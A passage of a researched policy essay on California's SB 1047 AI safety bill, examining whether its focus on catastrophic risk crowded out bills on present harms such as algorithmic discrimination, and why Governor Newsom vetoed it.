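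Supporters had been making this point all summer. In KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described the catastrophes he had in mind as relatively banal, so supporting the bill did not require believing in a murderous AI. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely 2024), Wiener, Teri Olle and Sneha Revanur said they were far more focused on catastrophe than on extinction.

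This is a good reply to the criticism that the harms were "existential", but not to the criticism that they were "hypothetical". A blackout caused by an AI-assisted attack is much easier to imagine than the end of humanity, but no AI model had caused a critical harm by August 2024. Lessig replied that the whole purpose of the bill was to act before such harms happened. He asked whether a lack of mass casualties from bioengineering would be a reason not to regulate it. Gandhi thought there were already warning signs, such as a study in which researchers had modified GPT-4 into a system that could do basic website hacking.

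Lessig was right that lawmakers do not have to wait for a disaster. The bill also applied to models larger than any on the market, so the lack of harm from existing models could not show that the next ones would be safe. But Lofgren's point still matters when time is short, because it is then reasonable to give some priority to harms that are certainly happening, unless the uncertain ones are bad enough to outweigh them. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, concluded after the veto that supporters and opponents generally wanted both innovation and safety, but differed over how likely and how imminent the various harms were.

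Ayrapetyan made a stronger case than Lofgren about what the bill missed. She distinguished generative AI, which produces text and images, from automated systems that make or shape decisions about people. The latter were already helping to determine who got a job, a loan, a home or a place in education. She gave the example of an algorithm trained mainly on data from white patients and then used to diagnose a patient who is not white. Ordinary institutions do harm by using such a system as intended, without any hacker or terrorist misusing it.

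She wanted California to regulate these decision systems, and regretted that legislators had narrowed AB 2013, the training-data bill, to generative AI. This does not mean she wanted SB 1047 to fail. A fellow from her organisation, quite possibly Ayrapetyan herself, had co-signed the voice actors' letter asking Newsom to sign both bills. The letter cited the same fall in public trust in AI as her article does.

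Victor Zhenyi Wang raised a deeper objection in *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), that the bill defined "safe" narrowly. The bill was concerned with critical harm, whereas the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as part of safety, so a model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang thought that people who speak of protecting all humanity often avoid the question "safety for whom?", although automated systems have mostly hurt particular groups, such as women and racial minorities applying for jobs. He overstated the bill's focus by listing human extinction among the incidents it mainly addressed, but his point about the meaning of safety does not depend on that.

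Adding these harms to the bill would probably not have helped much with most of them. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and a biased hiring program or a facial recognition system can cost far less. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted in September that the bill focused mainly on how companies developed their models, unlike other state efforts to curb misinformation, abuse or discrimination in what AI systems produce. Hanna's proposed ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations would have restrained the police, and it is hard to see how a duty to test frontier models before release could do that. Job loss is a different case because frontier models may well replace workers, but a safety test cannot determine whether an employer should replace its staff.

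Environmental impact would have fitted into the bill more easily than anything else on Lofgren's list. The bill covered the models that took the most computing power to train, so Wiener could have required their developers to publish how much electricity and water they used, though Lofgren did not suggest this.

He could also have applied the bill's mechanisms to a wider range of harms. Arnold and Toner thought that both doomers and ethicists could support independent audits, public reporting of incidents, more disclosure by companies and clearer liability for harm. SB 1047 had some version of each, but directed most of them at critical harm. An auditor already visiting a frontier developer might also have checked for discrimination. But a wider bill would probably have drawn more opposition. According to CalMatters, companies far outside the AI industry opposed the separate bill on algorithmic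 discrimination.

### Did talk of extinction suit the companies?

Wang also argued that phrases like "catastrophic risk" promote versions of safety that mostly benefit particular businesses and politicians, and that they shut down a fuller debate. He did not name these businesses or explain how SB 1047 would have helped them.

The focus on catastrophic risk might have helped AI companies in several ways. A warning that a product could end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. A reader who commented on Marcus's post called the bill "a gift to the industry" because it gave official backing to hype about the models. Alarm about the future may also make people less curious about biased or invasive products that companies already sell. And strict rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors, a worry that Goldman traced partly to Sam Altman of OpenAI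 asking Congress for regulation in May 2023.

The big AI companies fought the bill, which is the obvious reply to the claim that it served their interests. Meta told lawmakers that it would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google warned that it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, The Markup reported. OpenAI came out against it in August, arguing that serious AI risks were a national security matter and so should be left to the federal government. Anthropic asked for extensive changes. Astral Codex Ten mocked the idea that a bill opposed by three of the biggest AI companies was a plot to help them.

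This is strong evidence that SB 1047 did not suit most of the largest companies. It is weaker evidence about whether talk of extinction benefits them in general, because a company can gain from sounding worried and still oppose a law that would make it act on its stated concerns. Lovely argued something similar, calling the fight over SB 1047 a "mask-off moment" in which companies that had warned of extinction and asked for regulation rejected an attempt to regulate them. Marcus likewise thought the industry said one thing in public and another in private. If they were right, the companies' warnings may have been partly for show, but that was a reason to support a bill that would make their promises legally binding.

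By the summer of 2024, KQED noted, many people in the industry had also stopped talking about catastrophe and begun to call it science fiction. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also ran an investment firm, complained that the bill regulated "hypothetical risks of the technology rather than concrete risks of actual applications". He told Goldman that he would love to see rules against pornographic deepfakes. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, wanted to talk instead about autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams. Both may have been sincere, but the argument about present harms had become useful to companies that wanted to stop SB 1047, much as critics had earlier said extinction talk was.

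Lovely in turn accused the bill's opponents of distraction. He thought they were bringing up existential risk to keep people from looking at the bill's provisions, which were popular.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also lobbied against the bill on algorithmic discrimination, though Microsoft and OpenAI supported a bill to label AI-generated content. Their positions on these bills are one way to judge their concern for present harms. Somebody who mainly cared about discrimination had little reason to see the largest companies as allies. The companies' lobbying doesn't count against Hanna or Ayrapetyan, who had criticised SB 1047 for their own reasons.

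Lovely concluded that the real conflict was between "AI’s capitalists" and "a coalition of civil society groups, workers, and the broader public". This describes the lobbying fairly well. The bill's main opponents were businesses and their associations, while unions, youth groups and most of the public, at least as pollsters described the bill to them, supported it. Lovely's description fits the nonprofit critics less well. EFF and Mozilla had long records of fighting large companies, and Hanna worked for an institute founded by people who had left a large company. Some businesses also supported the bill.

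Having a common opponent also doesn't resolve EFF's worry about attention. Advocates for the discrimination bill and for SB 1047 could both distrust Google and still want the same legislators to spend their limited time on different things. Arnold and Toner had a more practical version of Lovely's view. They thought doomers and ethicists were helping technology lobbyists by attacking each other, and that the two camps would have more influence if they worked together on the measures both wanted.

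## Did the bill take time or attention from other AI protections?

There is little evidence that SB 1047 deprived Californians of any other protection against AI, though nobody seems to have looked very hard for it. The complaint that the bill crowded out other protections is easier to check as three questions: whether other bills failed because of SB 1047, whether talk of catastrophe made the public care less about present harms, and whether advocates moved money or staff away from those harms. The evidence on other bills is circumstantial. Three large experiments are relevant to public concern, and there is almost no evidence on money and staff.

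### The other AI bills of 2024

CalMatters reported that SB 1047 "got more attention than any other AI regulation bill" of 2024, but legislators sent Newsom more than a dozen AI bills at the end of that session. The table lists the main bills on present harms, including some that never reached him. CalChamber's end-of-session list is the source for most of the outcomes.

| Subject | Bill | Author or main backers | Outcome |
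|---|---|---|---|
| Digital replicas of living performers | AB 2602 | SAG-AFTRA | Signed |
| Digital replicas of dead performers | AB 1836 | SAG-AFTRA | Signed |
| Election deepfakes | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Assemblymembers Carrillo, Berman and Pellerin | All three signed |
| Training-data disclosure | AB 2013 | Supporters included the voice actors' association NAVA | Signed |
| Labels and detection tools for AI content | SB 942 | Senator Becker | Signed |
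| Broader labelling of AI content | AB 3211 | Assemblymember Wicks; Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI | No Senate vote |
| Use of children's data to train AI | AB 2877 | Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan | Stopped in a Senate committee |
| State purchasing of automated decision systems | SB 892 | Senator Padilla | Vetoed |
| Driverless trucks | AB 2286 | Teamsters | Vetoed |
| Algorithmic discrimination | AB 2930 | Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan; TechEquity, Consumer Reports | Shelved |

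Seven of these 12 bills became law. All seven dealt with AI-generated content (fake performances, fake campaign material and labelling) or with training data. The three bills that would have limited organisations' use of machines to make decisions or drive vehicles all failed. This fits Alex Hanna's complaint that California was doing too little about discrimination, but it does not show that those bills failed because of SB 1047.

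Lack of publicity does not seem to have hurt the bills that passed. CalMatters called several of them "sleeper hits" that were more targeted than SB 1047 and much less publicised. Business opposition did not always stop bills either. Newsom signed three that the Chamber of Commerce opposed: the two replica bills and AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label election deepfakes.

However, signing a bill did not guarantee much protection. Within weeks, a federal judge blocked most of AB 2839, another of the election laws, on free-speech grounds. SB 942 became law only after its author weakened it. The original version would have required AI companies to watermark everything their systems made, to standards the Chamber called technically impossible. The final version required hidden labels only where feasible and reasonable, and the Chamber dropped its opposition.

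The driverless-truck bill would have required a trained human in the cab of heavy autonomous trucks. Newsom had vetoed a very similar bill in September 2023, months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so his 2024 veto of the truck bill can be explained without SB 1047.

### How AB 2930 failed

AB 2930 is the bill most likely to have lost time or attention to SB 1047. It addressed the harm that critics mentioned most often, it failed in the same week that SB 1047 passed, and its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also worked on SB 1047.

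The bill covered automated decision tools, AI systems that make or significantly influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a home, a loan or a state benefit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Automated decision tools* (2024), cites an experimental recruiting program at Amazon as an example. Amazon had trained the program on ten years of job applications, mostly from men, and realised by 2015 that it was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

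AB 2930 would have required both the developer of a tool and the organisation using it to assess it for discrimination before it was used and every year afterwards. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the developer could not supply the tool, and the organisation could not use it, until the risk was reduced. This duty was much like the central one in SB 1047, but for a different harm. People would also have had the right to know that a tool was being used to judge them and to have the result explained. If the tool alone made the decision, they could ask for an alternative where technically feasible. Public prosecutors could seek $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination.

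The bill did well at first. The Assembly passed it 50 to 14, almost the same margin by which it later passed SB 1047. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on 2 July, the day the Assembly Judiciary Committee heard SB 1047. By then Bauer-Kahan had replaced a ban on "unjustified" differences in treatment with a ban on unlawful discrimination, as Google had asked. Committee staff called her amendments a reasonable compromise, but Google was still listed as an opponent.

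That list had 26 names, and the list of supporters had 12. Most of the opponents were insurers, banks, hospitals and their associations, and several groups of them asked for exemptions, arguing that other laws already regulated their industries. By the end of the session, nearly 100 companies opposed AB 2930, including Pfizer, the insurer Blue Shield of California and the dating company Bumble. Far fewer companies opposed SB 1047, because it regulated only a handful of AI developers. AB 2930 also regulated developers' customers, which could include any sizeable company that used software to choose staff, tenants or borrowers.

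The opponents included two civil-liberties groups, ACLU California Action and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). The staff analysis does not give their reasons. They may have thought the bill too weak, since it left enforcement to public officials and recent amendments had exempted companies' assessments from public-records requests. But EFF had complained in March that SB 1047 drew attention away from present harms, and by July it was opposing the year's main bill on one of those harms.

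On 15 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee narrowed the bill to employment alone. The bill had previously covered ten areas, including housing, health care, education, criminal justice and voting, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog noted that the amended bill also no longer covered state and local agencies.

What remained of the bill may not have been worth fighting for. Two state agencies, the Civil Rights Department and the California Privacy Protection Agency, were already drafting rules that CalMatters expected to curb discrimination by hiring software. In July a memo from the privacy agency, CPPA (2024), had warned of "significant overlap", probably between the full bill and the agency's own work. Bauer-Kahan withdrew the bill and told CalMatters that she would return with a stronger one. On 31 August Senator Thomas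 Umberg, whose committee had approved the bill in July, asked to have it moved to the inactive file, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024) puts the move about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned for the year.

### Was SB 1047 to blame?

Nobody involved seems to have blamed SB 1047 for AB 2930's failure. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity regretted the failure and welcomed SB 1047's passage in the same interview. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, who studies technology and marginalised workers, blamed the power of technology companies and told CalMatters that the legislature seemed to have been "captured". Bloomberg Law's *California AI Bias Bill Faces More Intense Tech Opposition* (2025) attributed AB 2930's withdrawal to the Appropriations Committee, which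 it said had "gutted" the bill.

California's appropriations committees decide on costly bills in large batches and usually announce the results without explaining them, so it is hard to tell why the Senate committee narrowed AB 2930. But that committee was not handling SB 1047 in August, because the bill had left the Senate in May and was in the Assembly. Bills could also be stopped at this stage for reasons other than business pressure. On the same day, the Assembly's appropriations committee held back a plan for a state AI research hub, even though the Chamber of Commerce supported it. The state was short of money, and AB 2930 would have given two agencies new work.

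SB 1047 could have hurt AB 2930 less directly, by taking up Bauer-Kahan's time, but it was one of many demands on her. Besides AB 2930, she authored the bills on dead performers and children's data, and others on privacy law and the legal definition of AI.

A better test is to compare how the same proposal fared in years with and without SB 1047. Bauer-Kahan first introduced AB 2930's proposal in 2023 as AB 331, which Senate staff called "substantially similar" to the later bill. AB 331 died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee before Wiener had published even his outline for a frontier AI bill. AB 2930 got further in 2024, the year of SB 1047, than AB 331 had in 2023.

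Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. The bill had two outside sponsors, TechEquity Action and SEIU California, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025), while AB 2930 had had none. The Assembly passed it 50 to 16, and it survived Senate Appropriations. Gordon told LAist that she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill it that week than for any other AI bill ever. Bauer-Kahan's office then announced in its *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) that the bill would be paused until the following year to allow talks with interested groups and the governor's office.

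The next day the bill went to the inactive file at Wiener's request, according to CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2025). Wiener, SB 1047's author, was probably carrying out Bauer-Kahan's decision, as Umberg probably had in 2024, rather than trying to stop a bill on discrimination. An Assembly member needs a senator to handle her bill on the Senate floor, and Wiener had voted for AB 1018 in committee.

The bill returned in a much narrower form in August 2026, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, does not list it among the main AI bills that passed that year. Unions had more success with SB 947, a narrower bill. It stops employers from relying only on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, and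 Newsom signed it in 2026, according to Alajaji's review of the session for EFF, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (2026).

The broad discrimination bill thus failed in 2023, 2024 and 2025, but SB 1047 was before the legislature only in 2024. The comparison is imperfect, because Wiener had another frontier AI bill, SB 53, in 2025, and industry lobbying grew over the period. But business strongly opposed the discrimination bill every time, which explains its repeated failure better than competition from SB 1047 does.

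### Did the public care less about present harms?

Crowding out could also work through public opinion. If people who hear about extinction stop worrying about biased software, legislators will feel less pressure to regulate it. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance.

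Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

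Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how much it would matter if it happened. As intended, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third.

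If the distraction hypothesis is correct, the same headlines should lower ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from those of the group that read nothing. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
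|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes were increases, though only one was clearly more than chance. The seventh was a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened. That result only just missed the usual threshold for significance, and it is the only finding in the article that supports the critics. The fall did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement about each kind of risk instead of one chosen at random. Based on its figures, any true reduction in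 the impact rating was probably no more than about 0.2 points out of ten.

Immediate harms also worried people more to begin with. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd given that existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps they did not take the extinction scenarios literally, or perhaps most people rate any harm that sounds bad in the top half of a ten-point scale.

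The experiments have limits. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. They measured the effect of reading five headlines once, whereas a campaign like the one over SB 1047 lasts for months. Hoes and Gilardi also thought their first capability question mixed up likelihood and impact, so they separated the two in later studies.

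A bigger problem is that a survey participant can rate every risk ten out of ten, while a legislator with one staff member working on technology cannot spend a full day on every bill. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks or support a petition, which comes closer to making them choose, but their main findings rest on the ratings. Hoes worded the conclusion cautiously in a University of Zurich release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

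No one seems to have published a replication by late 2026, or an experiment with the opposite result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that the findings count against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis. It adds that they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which were the main worries of SB 1047's critics.

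*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a related experiment in which 1,063 people responded to different messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The experiment compared the messages but did not test whether one distracted people from another. Still, if warnings about existential risk move people so little, they are unlikely to have displaced much public concern about jobs or children.

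### Did money or staff move?

There is no good evidence on whether advocates shifted money or staff to SB 1047 from work on present harms. No published budget, grant record or staff account seems to show a group doing so.

Official records would not show whether SB 1047 took time or attention from other AI protections. Organisations that lobby in California report their total lobbying spending every quarter and list the bills they lobbied on, but they do not have to divide the total between bills. Federal tax returns show how much a charity spent on lobbying in a year, but not which bills it lobbied on.

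The lists of supporters give a few hints. Sponsoring SB 1047 did not stop Economic Security California Action from registering support for AB 2930, and Consumer Watchdog supported both bills. TechEquity lobbied for AB 2930 and registered no position on SB 1047 in the spring, so SB 1047 probably took little of its time. SAG-AFTRA put far more work into its digital replica bills than into SB 1047.

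SEIU California's record fits the crowding-out explanation better. The union was on the June list of supporters for SB 1047 but not on the July list for AB 2930, although hiring software affects its members far more directly than biological weapons do. It may have disliked something in AB 2930's text or not sent a letter in time. A letter of support also takes little work, so SB 1047 is very unlikely to have kept the union from writing another. By the following year, the union was sponsoring AB 1018.

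Much of the effort behind SB 1047 was probably never available for other causes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund existed because of worries about catastrophic risk, which its parent charity's largest known donor shared. Without SB 1047, their money would more likely have gone to another safety project than to a campaign about tenant screening. Encode Justice is a more plausible case of diverted effort, because it had started out working on algorithmic bias and had few staff. It was not on the July list for AB 2930, but nobody has shown that SB 1047 was the reason.

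The effect on the bill's opponents is just as hard to trace. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist in the spring of 2024 and opposed both SB 1047 and AB 2930, the discrimination bill. If it hired the lobbyist because of SB 1047, that bill may have made AB 2930 harder to pass without taking time or attention from SB 1047's supporters. But CalMatters did not give OpenAI's reason, and the company might have hired a lobbyist anyway in a year with more than 50 AI bills.

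### What might have happened without SB 1047?

Other AI bills became law in 2024, so SB 1047 did not bring other work to a halt. It may still have taken time or attention from other protections, but there is no 2024 session without the bill to compare. Without it, Newsom might have signed more AI bills, or Senator Becker might have kept stricter rules in SB 942. Legislative leaders might also have been more willing to fight for AB 2930 if they had not been about to send the governor another AI bill that the largest companies strongly opposed.

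SB 1047 could equally have helped other AI protections. A controversial bill can make more modest ones look reasonable. It also draws reporters to a subject, and some articles about SB 1047 mentioned other bills that readers might not otherwise have heard of.

Colorado and Connecticut allow a rough comparison, since neither had an equivalent of SB 1047 in 2024. Colorado's governor approved a law against algorithmic discrimination that May, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that AB 2930 had many of the same provisions. Colorado's result fits the crowding-out theory, but a similar bill failed in Connecticut the same spring after the governor threatened to veto it. Two states are too few to prove anything, especially as California has more technology companies than either.

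Better evidence could come from Sacramento. CalMatters publishes hearing transcripts, so a researcher could measure how long committees spent on each AI bill from 2023 to 2025 and check whether bills on present harms got less time in 2024, the year of SB 1047. The researcher could compare news coverage in the same way. Interviews would probably reveal more, especially with Bauer-Kahan's staff and the members of Senate Appropriations, who could say whether anyone mentioned SB 1047 during the decision to limit AB 2930 to employment.

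## What part did the divisions play in the governor's veto?

The disagreements among nonprofit groups probably played only a small part in Newsom's veto. Companies, investors, business associations and members of Congress did most of the lobbying against SB 1047, and Newsom had publicly expressed concern about over-regulating AI months before they asked him for a veto. Digital-rights and open-source groups mainly gave him objections that he could repeat without appearing to speak for business.

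### Who pressed Newsom?

Opponents started asking for a veto before the bill had passed. Eight House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom on 15 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, followed a week later with *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). On 27 August, the day before the Assembly vote, eight organisations sent a letter that the R Street Institute published as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They said they came "from across the ideological spectrum", though most were business groups or free-market think tanks.

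More letters arrived once the bill reached the governor. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer technology companies, warned on 30 August that the bill would drive users to less safe foreign models. The California Chamber of Commerce and 13 other associations wrote on 6 September, and the National Venture Capital Association, one of the 13, wrote again on its own six days later (NVCA (2024)).

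Opponents also had more personal ways to reach Newsom. They hired leading lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to him, according to Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024). Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary in favour of the bill, names one of these lobbyists as Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor who worked for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ron Conway, an investor who fought the bill, was one of more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive the 2021 recall election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The newspaper also reported that Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the state on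 SB 1047 and dozens of other policies.

Among members of Congress, Zoe Lofgren did the most work against the bill. She wrote to Newsom and the Assembly speaker, and personally urged other legislators to vote no. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, was close to the governor and probably had more influence with him. White and Korte reported that many people saw her opposition as an attempt to undercut Wiener, who wanted her seat in Congress and might have to compete with her daughter for it.

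Supporters relied more on numbers and publicity. Unions, women's groups and artists sent public letters, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action counted more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September. Over 7,000 people signed a petition organised by Accountable Tech. Supporters had some personal influence too, since several of the artists had also helped Newsom in the recall.

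### What did he say before deciding?

At a summit on generative AI in Berkeley in May 2024, Newsom warned that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated or chased "a shiny object". The California Chamber of Commerce quoted this warning in its September letter, *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), and told him that SB 1047 was "precisely that bill". He had not named the bill in the quoted passage, but his warning suggests he was already receptive to the Chamber's argument.

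Newsom spoke directly about SB 1047 on 17 September, in an interview at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference with Marc Benioff, the company's head and godfather of Newsom's oldest child. TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024) reports that he was concerned about the bill's "outsized impact" and its "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He wanted to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said, "I can't solve for everything." He added that California dominated AI and that he did not want to lose that. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he called some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical".

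But Newsom also said he felt responsible for addressing the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he thought many people shared, including AI's biggest promoters. Backstage he had watched two leaders in the field argue over whether he should sign. He told the Los Angeles Times that the outcome on a bill like this "depends on who the last person on the call was". He may have been joking or flattering both sides, but the remark suggests he might not have made up his mind.

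### The veto message

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main objections to the bill's design. First, it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. Second, it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

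The first objection had some merit, because the $100 million threshold would have left out a dangerous new model that cost less. But fixing this would have required a broader bill, which Newsom did not propose.

The second objection applies less well to the harms the bill covered. Regulators can inspect a hospital or a bank that uses AI to make decisions, but someone who downloads a model to help build a weapon will not tell regulators. The developer may be the only party that can take precautions beforehand. Newsom was right that a developer would have had to test a large model even if nearly all its customers used it for trivial things, but the bill required those tests because a few customers might use the model to cause serious harm.

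Much of the rest of the message was in line with what supporters believed. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and wrote that California must adopt safety protocols. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought the state had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" as long as it was based on evidence. He thus rejected two arguments that the bill's opponents had made all summer. He also did not mention open-source software, which had been his most specific worry at Dreamforce.

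### Whose argument was it?

Newsom's second objection resembles what harms-focused groups had been asking for. In *How California lawmakers AI bills could set a new code of conduct*, Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told KQED that the state still needed laws on discrimination, transparency and "which use cases deserve a ban". The law firm Covington & Burling noted that the veto message echoed Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and California's failed counterpart, AB 2930.

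It also resembles the Chamber's main complaint. In April, CalChamber (2024) objected that SB 1047 regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". A business coalition repeated the phrase in May in SIIA's *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), and in its September letter the Chamber again objected to regulating technology "instead of the implementation and uses of it". The Chamber also anticipated Newsom's first objection, writing that the bill would leave harms from cheaper, more efficient models "unchecked".

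| Question | Newsom's veto message | California Chamber of Commerce | Harms-focused critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should rules depend on how people use AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the size threshold miss dangerous models? | Yes | Yes | Not a main concern |
| Should the state act now to prevent a catastrophe? | Yes, but not with this bill | No, the threats did not seem imminent | Present harms should come first |
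| Should California act without Congress? | Perhaps | It preferred national rules | Yes |

Newsom's wording is closer to the Chamber's than to anyone else's. He did not mention discrimination, the harm that critics such as Gordon raised most often. But the similar wording does not show that he took the argument from the Chamber, because Colorado had already passed a law based on how organisations use AI, and the idea was familiar to anyone who followed AI policy. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, pointed out in *What Comes After SB 1047?* that one of Newsom's own executive orders had already led to "use-based" rules for companies seeking state contracts.

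A governor also chooses the reasons in a veto message with the public in mind, and they may not be the ones that persuaded him. An objection made by both business and its critics would have been especially attractive, because he could use it without visibly taking a side. But the two sides meant different things by it. The Chamber wanted rules on uses instead of duties on developers, while Gordon wanted both and had welcomed the passage of SB 1047.

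Newsom's treatment of other bills is a better guide to what he meant. In 2024 he signed several laws about particular uses of AI, including one that requires health care providers to tell patients when AI has written a message about their health (Williams, 2024, *California Legislative Session Roundup*). But he vetoed the bill on driverless trucks, which are surely a high-risk use, and the one on the state's purchases of automated decision systems. He therefore seems to have favoured use-based rules mostly when they were narrow and cheap to follow.

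### Why did he veto it?

Most of the bill's supporters blamed the veto on industry pressure. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) made this case from the left, and an opinion piece in The Guardian stressed that investors had hired lobbyists close to the governor. Anonymous campaigners for the bill claimed that Newsom owed Conway favours for helping to organise technology leaders against the recall. Conway's donation and opposition are well documented, but the campaigners had just lost and offered no evidence of a bargain. They also claimed that nobody sincerely thought the bill covered too few models. The Chamber had made that criticism in writing, though it presumably did not want the state to regulate small models either.

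It is also hard to tell how far Newsom was responding to pressure and how far he was acting on his own convictions. He had been friendly with technology companies since his time as mayor of San Francisco, and California's budget depends heavily on income tax from people who work or invest in them. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in the city's politics, told White and Korte that he was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from that industry. He might have reached the same view even if no donor had called him. He did sometimes defy the companies. That year he signed a law against "addictive feeds" for children despite opposition from their trade associations.

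Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, thought Newsom's ambitions made him cautious, because angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for anyone considering a run for president. This is plausible but explains little by itself, since around six in ten likely voters in California supported the bill after hearing both sides, and a Democratic candidate also needs unions and Hollywood. KQED's *California Blinks* noted that Kamala Harris's candidacy had presumably put any presidential plans on hold.

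Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a simpler explanation. Few people in Sacramento could predict how the bill would affect the AI industry, and many people in that industry were calling the bill dangerous, so a veto may have seemed safer. This explanation fits Newsom's remark about the last caller better than the others do.

The bill's design also mattered, though perhaps more to the size of the opposition than to the veto. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) argued that SB 1047 had become "a lightning rod" partly because its first version included perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that worried open-source developers. Wiener had amended both by September, but the opponents had already organised.

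If Newsom's own objections to the design of SB 1047 decided the veto, it is strange that he did not raise them earlier. Wiener told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with Wiener's office while the bill was moving through the legislature. On the driverless-truck bill, by contrast, Newsom said he had offered several amendments that the bill's backers did not accept. He may have thought SB 1047 could not be fixed, or he may not have wanted to commit himself.

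The divisions among nonprofit groups could have made a veto easier. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) listed Mozilla, Google and the eight House Democrats among the "eclectic mix of critics" who had urged Newsom to veto the bill. Newsom's comment about a chilling effect on open source closely matched Mozilla's concern. But Lofgren and her colleagues had raised the same issue, as had the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had interviewed Newsom on stage earlier that year.

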